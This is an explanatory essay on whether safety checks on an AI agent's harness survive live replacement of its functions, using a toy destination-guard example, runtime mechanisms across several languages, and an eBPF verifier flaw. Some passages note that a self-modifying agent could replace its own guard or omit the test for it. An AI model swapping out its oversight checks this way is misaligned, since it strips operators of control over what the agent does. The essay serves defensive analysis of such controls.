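# Do Safety Checks on an AI Agent's Code Survive Hot-Swapping of Its Functions?

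## What is replaced, what is checked, and what it means for a check to survive

Hot swapping replaces a function, a named piece of a program that other pieces can call, without restarting the program. Installing a new version usually means shutting the program down and starting the new one. Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996), in *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, observe that users sometimes cannot accept the delay. Hayden, Magill and colleagues (2012), in *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates*, trace live replacement to telecommunications networks and financial transaction systems. The later uses they list include security patches to the Linux kernel and servers written in Erlang, a language with built-in support for the technique.

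Hot-swapping also has a use in AI agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that edit their own tools and control logic. If such an agent's code was checked for safety before it went into service, the result may no longer hold after the agent replaces a function, because the check covered the old code and the running program now includes new code.

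### The harness, the inference software and the weights

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that lets it act in repeated steps. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a Hugging Face glossary, describes the model alone as taking in text and producing text, with no memory between calls and no loop. The model can request a tool, such as a web search, but another program has to run it. That program, called the harness or, by many writers, the scaffold, assembles the text for the model, reads the reply, runs any tool the reply names, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Some writers use "scaffold" for the prompts and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop. The glossary also records a broader use, in which the harness is everything except the model. That sense is the one that matters for hot swapping, since any part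 of the harness can change while the agent is running.

People who speak of "the model's code" may mean the harness, the inference software, or the weights. The inference software is the program that runs the neural network. It loads the weights into memory and does the arithmetic that turns input text into output text. The weights are numbers set by training. They are data and contain no statements, functions or calls.

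Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, which they divide into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They put intermediate plans and other short-lived contents of a run in a separate execution state. The pair does not include the inference software, presumably because self-improving agents seldom modify it.

A check on code can cover the harness and the inference software. For the inference software, it might establish that the program never reads outside its own memory or that it multiplies matrices correctly. It will not establish which text the program produces, because that depends on the weights, and a type checker would accept any array of numbers of the right shape as weights. A similar limit applies to prompts, which are part of the harness but are text and influence the agent only through the weights.

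An AI agent's behaviour can change while its model's weights stay fixed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes complaints about Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to three product changes in March and April 2026, none of which touched the weights. Willison's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes one of them. When a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour, the harness was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. Another change added a system prompt instruction to be less verbose. Anthropic found that this instruction, combined with other prompt changes, hurt coding quality, and withdrew it after four days. A code check could in principle have caught the bug, since "clear once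 per resumption" is a rule about what the harness does, but no code check could have predicted the instruction's effect on coding quality.

Developers use evaluations for that kind of question. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as a test that gives an AI system an input and grades the output, and adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together. Outputs vary between runs, so evaluators repeat each task. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Rare failures are harder to detect, since an agent that does something forbidden once in a thousand runs has about a 90% chance of completing a hundred independent trials without a fault. An evaluation therefore estimates how often something happens with one combination of harness and weights. It does not prove anything about the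 code, and after a swap in the harness, the estimate describes a different agent from the one now running. Evaluations can also miss a good deal about the agent they tested. Anthropic's own evaluations, for example, did not at first reproduce the Claude Code faults.

### A toy harness and its safety property

To make the rest precise, we can use a very small harness with three functions. `plan` prompts the model for a message and a destination, `allowed` checks the destination, and `send` passes the message to the network.

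```
def plan(history):
    return model(history)

def allowed(dest):
    return dest in approved

def send(dest, msg):
    network_write(dest, msg)

approved = load_list()
history = []
while True:
    dest, msg = plan(history)
    if allowed(dest):
        send(dest, msg)
    history.append((dest, msg))
```

The agent's operator keeps a fixed list L of approved destinations, and the program stores its copy in the variable `approved`. The property is that no message goes to a destination that isn't on L. Working agents have similar restrictions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a network isolation feature that lets Claude Code connect only to approved servers. According to Anthropic's documentation, a proxy server outside the agent's sandbox enforces this by checking the requested hostname. The toy is a worse design but more useful as an example, because its test is inside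 the harness, where a swap can reach it.

The property is a safety property, a term that has an exact meaning. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, each the result of one atomic step from the state before (a program that stops repeats its last state for ever). A property is a set of executions. It holds for a program if every execution of the program is in the set. A safety property is one that forbids some "bad thing", and the bad thing must be irremediable. In symbols, P is a safety property if, for every execution σ,

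σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i ≥ 0 such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ and β is any infinite sequence of states. If an execution violates P, then, there is a definite point by which it has done so, and nothing that follows can repair it. In the toy the bad thing is a network write to a destination off L. Once the message has gone, no later step brings it back.

Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens, for instance that the program sends every message that has an approved destination. A harness that never sends anything satisfies the safety property but fails the liveness one.

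A check is any procedure that supports the claim that a property holds, whether a proof, a type check, a test or a human review. Some checks give much stronger support than others.

A proof of a safety property uses what Alpern and Schneider call an invariance argument, which relies on a statement that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad thing. For the toy program, the statement is that `approved` equals L and that `dest` is in L whenever the program is about to call `send`. Loading the list makes `approved` equal to L, and no later line changes it. The function `allowed` returns true only for members of `approved`, and the program reaches `send` only after `allowed` has returned true for the same `dest`. Only `send` writes messages to the network, so every message goes to a member of L. The proof assumes only that `plan` does not write to the network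 itself and does not alter `approved`. The destination that `plan` returns can be anything. Because the proof treats the model's output as arbitrary, it does not require understanding the model's weights.

An ordinary type check establishes much less, only that `allowed` takes a string and returns true or false, and that `send` receives two strings. A version of `allowed` that returns true for every destination has the same type. A programmer can get more out of types by making `send` accept only values of a special type, `ApprovedDest`, that only `allowed` can create. The type checker then rejects any program that calls `send` without a value from `allowed`, but it still doesn't check whether `allowed` approves the right destinations. Hayden and colleagues say of live updates in general that type safety excludes obviously wrong behaviour but is not enough for correctness.

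A test runs the program on chosen cases. For example, one might replace `plan` with a stub that returns a destination not on the list, run the loop once and confirm that nothing reaches the network. This is evidence that the property holds for that destination and that state of the program. Hayden and colleagues describe a middle course, in which the programmer writes something like a test but leaves some values open, and a tool must consider every value they could take. An evaluation that uses the real model instead of the stub measures how often the model proposes a forbidden destination. If the model never proposes one, the evaluation has not tested the branch of the harness that refuses them.

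### Two senses of incremental compilation

A hot swap requires a way to get new code into a running program. "Incremental compilation" can mean this, but it more often means something that doesn't change running programs.

Incremental compilation, in the ordinary sense, means that a compiler (the program that translates source text into machine code) reuses work from earlier runs. rustc-dev-guide's *Incremental compilation* explains how the Rust compiler does this. The compiler divides its work into queries and records which queries used the results of which others. On the next run, it marks a query green if its result is unchanged and red if its result has changed. It does not rerun a query whose inputs are all green. If an input is red, it reruns the query and marks it green if the result is the same as before, so the queries that depend on it may not need to rerun. Compilation produces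 a new program that somebody then has to start, so a check on the new source covers the program's run from its first step.

In the interactive sense, the compiler is part of the running system. Poplog, an AI development environment from the University of Sussex, worked this way. Smith, Sloman and Gibson (1992), in *Poplog's Two-level Virtual Machine Support for Interactive Languages*, contrast it with batch compilation, in which the programmer compiles source files to object files and then links them into an executable program. A Poplog programmer could edit and recompile one procedure without relinking the whole system, which required the system to keep its dictionary of names available at run time. *Interactive programming*, a teaching text for Poplog's Pop-11 language, says that code compiled earlier automatically uses the new version of a procedure unless the programmer has declared the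 procedure constant.

The same text concludes that "there is not really any such thing as a program in Pop-11", only a sequence of definitions and commands that can go on indefinitely. It presents this as good for reliability, since a programmer can test each new piece before adding the next. That is plausible for testing pieces, but a proof is harder to rely on because it applies to specific code, and here the code can change after the run has begun.

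### A running program as a pair

One can write a running program as a pair (s, c), where c is its code and s its state. The state includes the contents of memory and also the work still to do. Hayden and colleagues list these separately, as a program, a heap (the stored data) and the expression that the machine is currently evaluating; s puts the last two together. Ordinary execution changes s and leaves c as it was:

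(s₀, c) → (s₁, c) → (s₂, c) → …

An update supplies new code c′ and a state transformer T, which converts the existing data into the form c′ expects. The update takes the program from (s, c) to (T(s), c′). If the data can stay as they are, T changes nothing. In Hayden and colleagues' model, a patch consists of exactly these two parts and can take effect only at an update point, which the programmer marks in the code. A call already in progress finishes with its old code because its remaining steps are part of the expression being evaluated. The state can therefore still contain old code after c′ replaces c.

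The question about checks can now be put exactly. A successful proof about c establishes that every run of c from one of its starting states is in P. A proof about c′ establishes the same for c′ and its own starting states. The run with a swap in it looks like this:

(s₀, c) → … → (sₖ, c) ⇒ (T(sₖ), c′) → …

Up to sₖ, the run is the beginning of a run of the old code, so the bad thing has not yet happened. The run then continues under the new code from T(sₖ), which need not be a starting state of c′, or even a state that c′ could reach by itself. Both proofs remain valid, but neither covers this run.

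Suppose a new version of `allowed` in the toy example looks destinations up in a table that also gives a maximum message length for each. If the new harness starts afresh, it builds the table from the operator's list, and the proof of the property is much the same as before. In a live update, T has to supply the table. T's author might fill it from `history`, assuming these are the destinations the agent has been using. The types would all be correct, but the property would fail because `history` also contains destinations that `allowed` refused.

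A check survives a swap if its result, together with what someone has shown about the new function and the transformer, implies that the property holds for the swapped run. The amount of additional work is what matters in practice. If everything has to be checked again, the old result meets this definition but saves no work.

As a general test, Gupta and colleagues proposed that an update is valid if the updated program eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached by itself. From that state on, the program can do only what a fresh run of c′ could have done. This helps with the toy property, because each forbidden write is a violation whatever came before it. The test does not cover the steps between the swap and that state. It is also not enough for a property that depends on history, such as first-come-first-served, because a request from before the swap may still be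 waiting.

Hayden and colleagues object to the definition on other grounds. A new version of the file server vsftpd limited the number of connections from a single host. If a host already had more connections open than the limit, and kept them open, a live update that preserved them would never reach a state of the new version and so would count as invalid, while an update that cut off every user would count as valid. Hayden and colleagues conclude that programmers should specify the properties they expect of an update instead of relying on one definition for all programs. Gupta and colleagues themselves proved that validity in their sense is undecidable, so no procedure can give the right answer for every program and every update. They instead worked out sufficient conditions for a procedural language, accepting that some harmless updates will fail to meet them.

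## How a running program replaces a named function

The update (s, c) ⇒ (T(s), c′) changes all the code at once. A real runtime changes it in several steps, and some of the old code can usually still run afterward. Suppose an operator finds a fault in `allowed`, the function that checks destinations in the toy harness, and wants to repair it without stopping the agent.

The compiler first translates the new source text into machine code or into bytecode, which is a list of instructions for an interpreter. The runtime puts the result in free memory and leaves the old body where it is, because a call may be halfway through the old body and the new one may be longer. No call runs the new code until the runtime changes the binding, which is the link from the name `allowed` to the code that a call to that name runs. The runtime can free the old body's memory once nothing can reach it. Until then,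 the old body is a stale copy, which is old code that can still run after its name is linked to new code.

The old version of a function can remain in use after the program replaces it. A call already in progress normally continues in the old body. The program may have saved a reference to the old function in a variable or a list. The compiler may also have inlined the function, copying its body into a caller to avoid the overhead of a call.

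### Function cells and saved references

Lisp has the simplest binding. A name in Lisp is a data object called a symbol, and each symbol has a slot, the function cell, for a pointer to a function. An ordinary call to `allowed` fetches the pointer from the cell and jumps to the code it points to. Redefining `allowed` writes a new pointer into the cell, and every later call that goes through the cell runs the new body, including calls from older code. Pop-11 works much the same way, except that a procedure is the value of an ordinary variable.

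A program can bypass the cell by storing the function itself (`#'allowed` in Lisp) instead of its symbol (`'allowed`). Suppose the harness keeps a list of guards to run before each message. If the list contains the function, the harness will keep running the old version after the redefinition, whereas with the symbol, Lisp looks in the cell at each call and finds the repaired version.

Python has the same distinction, and it is easier to overlook there because an ordinary import statement saves a reference. A Python module is a file of code, and when Python loads it, the module gets a dictionary that maps names to objects. Suppose the toy harness's programmer has split it into two modules and made a mistake in `allowed`:

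```
# guard.py
approved = load_list()

def allowed(dest):
    return any(dest.endswith(a) for a in approved)
```

```
# harness.py (plan and send as before)
from guard import allowed

def run():
    history = []
    while True:
        dest, msg = plan(history)
        if allowed(dest):
            send(dest, msg)
        history.append((dest, msg))
```

If `example.com` is on the operator's list, this version of `allowed` also accepts `badexample.com`. The operator opens a console inside the running process, replaces the function and tests the result:

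```
import guard

def exact(dest):
    return dest in guard.approved

guard.allowed = exact
guard.allowed("badexample.com")    # False
```

The test passes, but the agent can still send messages to `badexample.com`. When `harness.py` loaded, its import statement copied the reference to `allowed` into the module's own dictionary. The process therefore has two bindings called `allowed`, and the operator has changed the one that the loop doesn't use. The manual for Python's *unittest.mock*, a library that substitutes objects during tests, warns about the same mistake and says to patch a name where the program looks it up, which may not be where the program defines it.

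Here the operator should also have assigned `exact` to `harness.allowed`. That would have worked even while `run` was looping, because Python looks up the global name on every pass. If the programmer had instead written `import guard` and called `guard.allowed(dest)`, the operator's first assignment would have been enough.

Editing `guard.py` and reloading it would not have helped either. Cannon explains in *importlib*, the documentation of Python's import system, that a reload compiles the file again, runs its top-level statements and updates the names in that module's dictionary. References held elsewhere still point to the old objects. If `allowed` were a method and the harness had created an object of its class at the start, that object would keep the faulty method. A name that the new file no longer defines also keeps its old value, so deleting a dangerous function from the source and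 reloading leaves the function in the process. The reload would also run `load_list()` again, so it could change data as well as code.

A Python programmer can update a function everywhere it is referenced by keeping the function object and assigning new bytecode to its `__code__` attribute. Each module that imported the function then runs the new body on its next call.

Compiled C code usually doesn't look functions up in a cell or a dictionary, because an ordinary call instruction contains the function's location. Live patching systems for the Linux kernel therefore leave the callers alone and redirect execution at the start of the old function. Ksplice, an early system of this kind, writes a jump instruction there. The Linux kernel's *Livepatch* document describes the current mechanism, which uses the kernel's function tracer. The compiler provides a known location near the entry of each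 function, where the tracer inserts a call to a handler that passes control to the replacement. The redirection has to happen before the old function changes the stack or its parameters, so that the new function receives the call as the caller made it.

Redirecting a function at its entry also works for most saved references. A pointer to a C function is normally the address of its entry, so a call through an old pointer still reaches the redirection. The saved reference that made the operator's repair fail in Python would have been harmless here.

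### Calls that have not returned

An active call to `allowed` finishes in the old body, but this seldom matters because the call lasts a tiny fraction of a second. An active call to `run` never returns. Assigning a new function to `harness.run` affects only later calls, and there are none, so the old loop continues until the process ends. Many servers and agents have a main loop like this.

An Erlang process, a lightweight thread with its own memory, usually loops by running a function that calls itself as its last step. According to Erlang/OTP's *Compilation and Code Loading*, code is replaced one module at a time, and the runtime can hold two versions of a module, called current and old. A call that includes the module's name, such as `m:loop()`, always runs the current version, while a plain `loop()` stays in the version that made the call. The manual's example process makes plain calls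 until it receives the message `code_switch`, and then calls `m:loop()`. The programmer therefore sets the update point by putting that call in the loop.

If the toy harness were an Erlang module containing both the loop and `allowed`, and all its calls were plain, the running process would keep using the old loop and the old `allowed` even after a repaired version was loaded. According to the manual, saved function values must also be written with the module's name to follow a replacement.

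Erlang also limits how long old code can stay loaded. When someone loads a third version of a module, the runtime removes the oldest and terminates every process still running it. A 2012 mailing-list post, *Loading Object Code Contained in a Binary*, shows this at the Erlang prompt, where one reload leaves a process running and the next terminates it. The post recommends `soft_purge`, which removes old code only if no process is using it and otherwise returns false. If the old code is a faulty guard, termination at least guarantees that it is gone, but it also ends the agent's run.

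In Java, the unit of replacement is the class, and one request can redefine several. According to OpenJDK's *Instrumentation* specification, active calls to a redefined method continue with the original bytecode, and new calls use the new method. Static variables, which belong to the class as a whole, keep their values, and the class's initialisation code doesn't run again. A list of approved destinations in a static variable would therefore survive the swap unchanged, whereas a Python reload would rebuild it.

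Comments in the source code of HotSpot, Oracle's Java virtual machine, describe the steps. The thread that requests the change parses the new class, verifies its bytecode and compares it with the existing class. HotSpot then stops the program's threads in a known state, called a safepoint, and installs the new parts. Old methods may still be running, and their bytecode refers by number to entries in the class's constant pool, a table of names and constants. HotSpot keeps the old entries in their original order and appends the new ones, so that those numbers still refer to the right entries.

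Installing everything at one safepoint should make later calls to all the redefined methods switch versions together, but the specification doesn't guarantee this. OpenJDK's *JDK 6227506* is an unresolved request for a guarantee that once any call has reached a new method, calls to the other redefined methods will reach their new versions too.

The Linux kernel makes the change separately for each task, or thread of execution. It switches a sleeping task to the patch if none of the affected functions is on the task's stack, the record of its active calls. It can also switch a task as it leaves the kernel and returns to an ordinary program. Before the switch, the task calls the old versions of all the patched functions, and afterwards it calls the new ones. During the transition, a function's name therefore has two bindings, and which one applies depends on the task making the call.

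The transition usually takes a few seconds, but a task that stays inside an old function can delay it indefinitely. Every 15 seconds the kernel interrupts or wakes the remaining tasks so that they can switch. An administrator can force the transition, but the Linux kernel documentation warns that this may harm the system and advises planning a reboot afterwards. After a forced transition, the kernel permanently disables removal of the patch modules, because a task might still be asleep in their code.

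Kernel threads are particularly difficult because, like `run`, they are typically infinite loops. On processor architectures where the kernel can't read stacks reliably, the documentation suggests adding a switching point to each loop, at a place where the thread holds no locks and its data are in a well-defined state. Erlang programmers similarly choose where to put the qualified call.

### Copies inside other functions

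If the compiler has inlined `allowed` into `run`, the machine code for `run` contains the test itself and does not look up the name `allowed`. Rebinding `allowed` therefore has no effect on this copy of the test.

The reference work *Common Lisp the Language, 2nd Edition* allows a compiler to assume that a function's call to its own name refers to that same function, which lets it turn some recursion into a simple loop. When compiling a file, the compiler may also assume that a call to a function defined in the file refers to that definition. If somebody redefines one of these functions at run time, the program's behaviour is unspecified. The programmer can prevent both assumptions by declaring the function `notinline`.

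The Lisp standard, as reproduced on Franz's *Semantic Constraints* page, also allows the compile-time definition to prevail when it differs from the run-time one. If a Lisp guard is in the same file as its caller, the caller may therefore keep using the faulty version after the guard is repaired, as happened with the Python guard. Unlike the Lisp source, the Python source shows the cause, in an import statement.

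An inlined copy of a function in the Linux kernel has no entry point of its own, so redirection can't reach it. To handle this, Ksplice and Red Hat's later system, kpatch, compile the kernel with and without the source change when building a patch, then compare the resulting machine code. If the compiler inlined the changed function into a caller, the caller's machine code differs too, and the patch can include a new version of the caller.

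Runtimes that compile code during execution can instead record what each piece of compiled code relies on.

1. When the compiler inlines `allowed` into `run`, the runtime records that the compiled code for `run` depends on the present definition of `allowed`.
2. When someone redefines `allowed`, the runtime finds the code that depends on it and marks that code as unusable. Later calls to `run` use the interpreter or newly compiled code.
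3. If `run` is active, the runtime deoptimises it. It works out what state an interpreter would have reached at the same point, builds that state from the contents of the compiled call, and continues from there. The next time round the loop, `run` makes a real call to `allowed` and gets the new body.

If the swap happens while the program is executing the inlined test, the runtime has to rebuild two active calls, one to `run` and one to the old `allowed`. In Java, the call to `allowed` finishes with its original bytecode, like any other active call.

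In *World Age in Julia*, Belyakova, Chung and colleagues (2020) describe recompilation and deoptimisation as usually necessary for compiling dynamic languages efficiently. Supporting them complicates the compiler and prevents some optimisations. HotSpot discards dependent code while the program is at the safepoint, before installing the new class.

The records can be incomplete. For some standard library methods, the Java compiler substitutes a built-in version, called an intrinsic, for the method's bytecode. OpenJDK's *JDK 8013579*, an unresolved bug report, notes that the compiler does this without checking whether someone has redefined the method. A replacement could therefore work while the interpreter is running the caller, then stop working once the compiler optimises the caller. A test run just after the swap would not reveal the problem. This bug would not affect the toy's `allowed`,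 which isn't a library method, but it might affect a library method that `allowed` calls.

Dependency records of this kind cover only compiled code. A proof about `run` may rely on the definition of `allowed` as much as the machine code does, but redefining `allowed` doesn't mark the proof as out of date.

### Julia's world age

Julia, a language for scientific computing, compiles functions aggressively and avoids having to deoptimise active calls. It does so by delaying the effect of a redefinition. Belyakova and colleagues illustrate the rule with a program like this one:

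```
g() = 2
f(x) = (eval(:(g() = $x)); x * g())

f(42)    # 84
f(42)    # 1764
```

The function `f` uses `eval`, which runs code the program has constructed, to redefine `g` so that it returns `x`. It then multiplies `x` by `g()`. In Clojure, a dialect of Lisp, an equivalent program returns 42 × 42 = 1764 on the first call because the new `g` takes effect immediately. Julia returns 42 × 2 = 84 on the first call because `f` keeps using the `g` that existed when the call began. The second call uses the new `g`.

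Julia implements this with a counter, the world age, which goes up whenever the program defines a method (Julia's word for one implementation of a function). Each method has a birth age and, once something replaces or deletes it, a death age. A call from the top level (the prompt or the outermost level of a program) starts with the counter's current value as its age, and calls made inside it ordinarily use only methods that existed at that age.

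To reason about the rule, Belyakova and colleagues replace the counter with tables of methods. The state of a program is a pair ⟨M, e⟩, where M is the global table and e is the expression still to evaluate. A top-level call receives a frozen copy of the table, written here as a subscript. If M₀ is the table before the redefinition, and M₁ is M₀ with the new `g` added, the first call goes like this:

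⟨M₀, (f(42))⟩ → ⟨M₀, (f(42))_M₀⟩ → … → ⟨M₁, (42 × g())_M₀⟩ → ⟨M₁, (42 × 2)_M₀⟩ → … → ⟨M₁, 84⟩

By the third state shown, the global table has changed, but the unfinished expression still carries M₀. In the earlier notation, the swap has replaced c, while s keeps a copy of the old c until the call ends. The compiler can therefore turn `x * g()` into `x * 2` without having to undo the change mid-call. Belyakova and colleagues prove that inlining and two related optimisations are correct under this rule. Julia recompiles code that depended on the old `g` when a later top-level call needs that code.

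A Julia program can fail when it defines a function and then calls it right away. In an example from Belyakova and colleagues, a function running in world age 26806 creates another with birth age 26807, and calling the new function raises an error. The built-in function `invokelatest` calls the newest version instead, but it is slower than a normal call. The researchers analysed all 4,011 packages in Julia's registry in August 2020 and estimated that the world-age rule might affect 4–9% of them. Only 71 used `invokelatest`. The researchers take this as a sign that the rule suits most programmers, though it may also mean that few packages redefine functions while running.

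Some libraries combine the two kinds of call. The web server Genie, which *A Type System for Julia* (2023) also uses as an example, tries a normal call and falls back on `invokelatest` if an exception occurs. Belyakova and colleagues point out that if an old version of the function exists, the normal call may succeed and run the wrong code. The exception may also come from inside the function, and then the fallback runs the function again and repeats its side effects. If the toy harness called `send` this way, and `send` failed just after writing to the network, the message would go out twice.

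A Julia version of `run` would never call a repaired `allowed`, because its loop never returns to the top level. To call the new version, the programmer would have to write `invokelatest(allowed, dest)` in the loop. The delay applies to functions but not to global variables, whose values change at once. If an update gave `approved` a new format and supplied a new `allowed` to read it, the running loop would apply the old function to the new data.

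### What the runtimes check

Most of these runtimes check the form of the new code, or its types, but none checks the program's own safety property. Java's redefinition is the strictest. HotSpot verifies the bytecode and enforces the specification's limits on replacements, which may change method bodies but may not add, remove or rename fields or methods, change a method's signature, or change what the class inherits from. If any class in the request fails, the virtual machine redefines none of them. These rules would prevent an update from adding a field for a table of message lengths, but like an ordinary type check, they would accept an `allowed` that returned true for every destination.

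The Linux kernel rejects a patch if it can't find a function that the patch names in code already loaded. It also doesn't allow patches to the functions that perform the redirection, since patching them would cause an infinite loop. It doesn't examine what a replacement function does. Python checks even less, and lets the assignment `guard.allowed = 7` replace a function with a number. The error comes only when something tries to call the number. The Python mock library has an option, intended for tests, that makes a substitute accept only the original function's parameters.

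Erlang programmers can add their own check by naming an `on_load` function in a module, which the runtime calls when it loads the module. If the function returns anything but `ok`, the runtime unloads the new code and keeps the current version in use. Before Erlang/OTP 19, a failed `on_load` could leave the system with no working version that new calls could reach. A programmer could use `on_load` to check that `allowed` rejects some forbidden destinations. But the test would be part of the new module, so whoever wrote the replacement would also write its test, and an agent that patches itself could omit it.

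| Design | Unit of replacement | Moment of effect | Old code that can survive | What the runtime checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisp or Pop-11 cell | One function | Next call through the cell | Active calls, saved function objects, inlined or fixed calls | Little beyond whether the source compiles |
| Python attribute assignment | One name in one module | Next lookup of that name | Active calls, references imported or saved elsewhere | Nothing at the time of assignment |
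| Erlang code loading | One module | Next call that includes the module's name | Processes still in the old version, until a third load terminates them | That the object code loads and any `on_load` function returns `ok` |
| Java class redefinition | One or more classes | Next call to the method | Active calls; intrinsics may also ignore the new bytecode | Valid bytecode, with the same fields, methods, signatures and inheritance |
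| Linux live patching | A set of functions | When each task switches | Calls by tasks that have not switched, inlined copies that the patch misses | That the named functions exist and, for sleeping tasks, that none is on the stack |
| Julia world age | One method | Next call from the top level, or a call through `invokelatest` | Methods used by any top-level call already in progress | At each call, that a visible method accepts the argument types |

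## When a proof about the caller still covers a replaced function

None of the runtimes checks that a new `allowed` refuses the right destinations, so somebody has to work out whether the existing proof about the harness still applies. It does if the proof used only a description of what `allowed` does and the new function fits that description. A proof that went through the body of `allowed` line by line applies only to that body.

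Programmers call such a description a contract. It states what the function requires of its caller, what it guarantees on return, and what effects it may have, such as writing to the network or altering a variable that other functions use.

Modular verification means proving a program correct one function at a time. The proof of each function shows that its body fulfills its contract, provided the caller meets the contract's requirements. Where the body calls another function, the proof shows that the call meets that function's requirements, then uses only what that function's contract guarantees, not the code inside it.

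### Contracts for the toy harness

These contracts are enough to prove that no message goes to a destination off the operator's list L:

| Function | Requires | Guarantees on return | May change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `plan(history)` | Nothing | Two strings, a destination and a message | Nothing |
| `allowed(dest)` | `approved` equals L | If the result is true, `dest` is in L | Nothing |
| `send(dest, msg)` | `dest` is in L | Nothing | The network, by writing to `dest` only |

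The proof has the same steps as the earlier one, but it takes each fact from a contract instead of a function's body. `plan` must not change `approved`, so the requirement of `allowed` holds. The guarantee of `allowed` then satisfies the requirement of `send`. None of the three functions may change `approved`, so it still equals L when the next pass of the loop begins.

The earlier proof relied on a fact about the whole program, that only `send` writes messages to the network. The contracts replace this with requirements on individual functions, and the contracts for `plan` and `allowed` rule out network writes. Anyone who replaces `allowed` can therefore check the new version against its contract without reading the rest of the harness.

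### The replacement rule

Let pre, post and eff stand for the requirements, guarantee and permitted effects in the old contract, and pre′, post′ and eff′ for those in the new one. The new function can replace the old one if, for every input x and result r (where x includes any shared data that the function reads),

pre(x) ⇒ pre′(x)

pre(x) ∧ post′(x, r) ⇒ post(x, r)

eff′ ⊆ eff

The new function must accept every input that the old contract allowed, guarantee at least as much, and change nothing that the old contract protected. A proof about a caller then still holds. The caller already satisfies the old precondition, pre, so the new precondition, pre′, also holds. The new body therefore guarantees post′, which implies the postcondition post that the proof used. The new function also leaves unchanged whatever the proof assumed would stay the same. The rule assumes that each call runs from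 start to finish in one version, so a swap during an active call needs a separate argument.

Suppose the operator wants to suspend some destinations for a while, and the update supplies a list of them called `paused`:

```
def allowed(dest):
    return dest in approved and dest not in paused
```

This version passes because it still returns true only for members of L and changes nothing. It would have failed if the old contract had required `allowed` to return true exactly when `dest` is in L. A proof of the liveness property, that the program sends every message with an approved destination, would need that stronger contract, so the same swap can preserve the safety proof and break the liveness proof.

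The next version has the right types but breaks the safety proof. Its programmer wants to record every destination that the agent asks for:

```
seen = approved

def allowed(dest):
    ok = dest in approved
    seen.append(dest)
    return ok
```

In Python, `seen = approved` gives the same list a second name rather than copying it. When the agent first asks for a forbidden destination, `allowed` correctly returns false but also adds the destination to `approved`. If the agent asks for it again, `allowed` returns true and the harness sends the message.

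The new function still takes a string and returns true or false, and its answer is right whenever `approved` equals L at the start of the call. It would pass a test that tries each forbidden destination once. It violates the old contract only through its side effects, because that contract required `approved` to stay unchanged. The proof about the loop fails at the step where `approved` must still equal L for the next pass.

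A replacement can also require more than the old contract guarantees. The version of `allowed` that reads maximum message lengths from a table requires `approved` to be such a table, but the old contract guaranteed only a list. This replacement is safe only if the update also converts the data.

### How Linux verifies eBPF programs

A flaw in the Linux kernel had the same form as the faulty `allowed`. The types matched, but the check missed an effect. The flaw arose in eBPF, which loads small programs into a running kernel, for example to examine each incoming network packet. These programs run as machine code with the kernel's privileges, so a bad one could corrupt memory or crash the machine.

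The kernel therefore verifies each program at load time. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* explains that the verifier follows the possible paths through the program and records what each register could contain. If a register could hold any number from 10 to 30 and the program tests whether it exceeds 20, the verifier follows one path with 10 to 20 and another with 21 to 30. It rejects programs that might never terminate, and network programs that might access memory outside the packet.

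Before Linux 5.6, the verifier rechecked a function's body at every call. *bpf: Introduce function-by-function verification* (Starovoitov, 2020) changed this for global functions, which are those the programmer has not marked `static`. The verifier now checks each global function once, for all arguments that the types permit, but still follows each call into static functions. According to eBPF Docs' *Functions*, the check on a global function covers every permitted value even if the program only ever passes the number 123, so the programmer may have to add tests to the function before the verifier accepts it.

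When the verifier reaches a call to a global function, it checks the argument types, skips the body and treats the result as an unknown number. The function's type signature serves as its contract. It requires arguments of certain types and guarantees a number, but doesn't cover the function's effects.

Starovoitov concluded that programmers could later replace a global function with an equivalent one of the same type without affecting the safety of its caller. Later that month, Starovoitov's *bpf: Introduce dynamic program extensions* made such replacements possible. An extension program can replace a global function in a loaded program, even while that program is running. The kernel verifies the extension's body and compares its signature with that of the function it replaces, including the number, kinds and sizes of the arguments and the type of the result. A comment in the code describes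 a successful comparison as a "99% match" and says the verifier checks the last 1%. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_EXT* also treats matching types as enough for a safe replacement.

The main user of this feature is libxdp, a library that lets several packet-processing programs share one network interface. xdp-tools' *Protocol for atomic loading of multi-prog dispatchers* describes a dispatcher program that calls up to ten placeholder functions in turn. libxdp replaces these placeholders with users' programs. Each placeholder returns the value of a variable marked `volatile`, which prevents the compiler from working out that value and producing a dispatcher that relies on it.

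### The effect that the signature left out

Nick Zavaritsky, an eBPF user, reported the flaw in December 2024. The program below is a simplified version of the reported example, with new names:

```
int filter(packet *pkt)
{
    int *p = start_of(pkt);
    if (p + 1 > end_of(pkt))
        return DROP;
    adjust(pkt);          /* a global function */
    *p = 42;
    return PASS;
}
```

The test at the top makes sure that the packet has room for an integer at `p`, so the verifier allows the later write to `*p`. But the program calls `adjust` between the test and the write. Some helpers, which are kernel functions that eBPF programs can call, may move the packet's data. If `adjust` calls one such helper, `bpf_skb_pull_data`, `p` may then point to memory that the kernel has freed.

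The verifier already handled direct calls to these helpers by discarding everything it had established about packet pointers, so the program had to test those pointers again. Zingerman (2024), in *Packet pointer invalidation and subprograms*, explained why this failed for global functions. The verifier checks `adjust` separately from its callers, and `p` doesn't exist in `adjust`, so the verifier has nothing to discard. When it checks `filter`, it skips the body of `adjust` and misses the helper call. Zavaritsky found that marking the function `static` made the verifier correctly reject the program.

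This flaw led to two entries in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, both published on 5 May 2025. OSV's *CVE-2024-58098* (2025) describes the case in which `adjust` calls the helper from the start. In that case, the verifier accepts a program that is unsafe even before any function is replaced.

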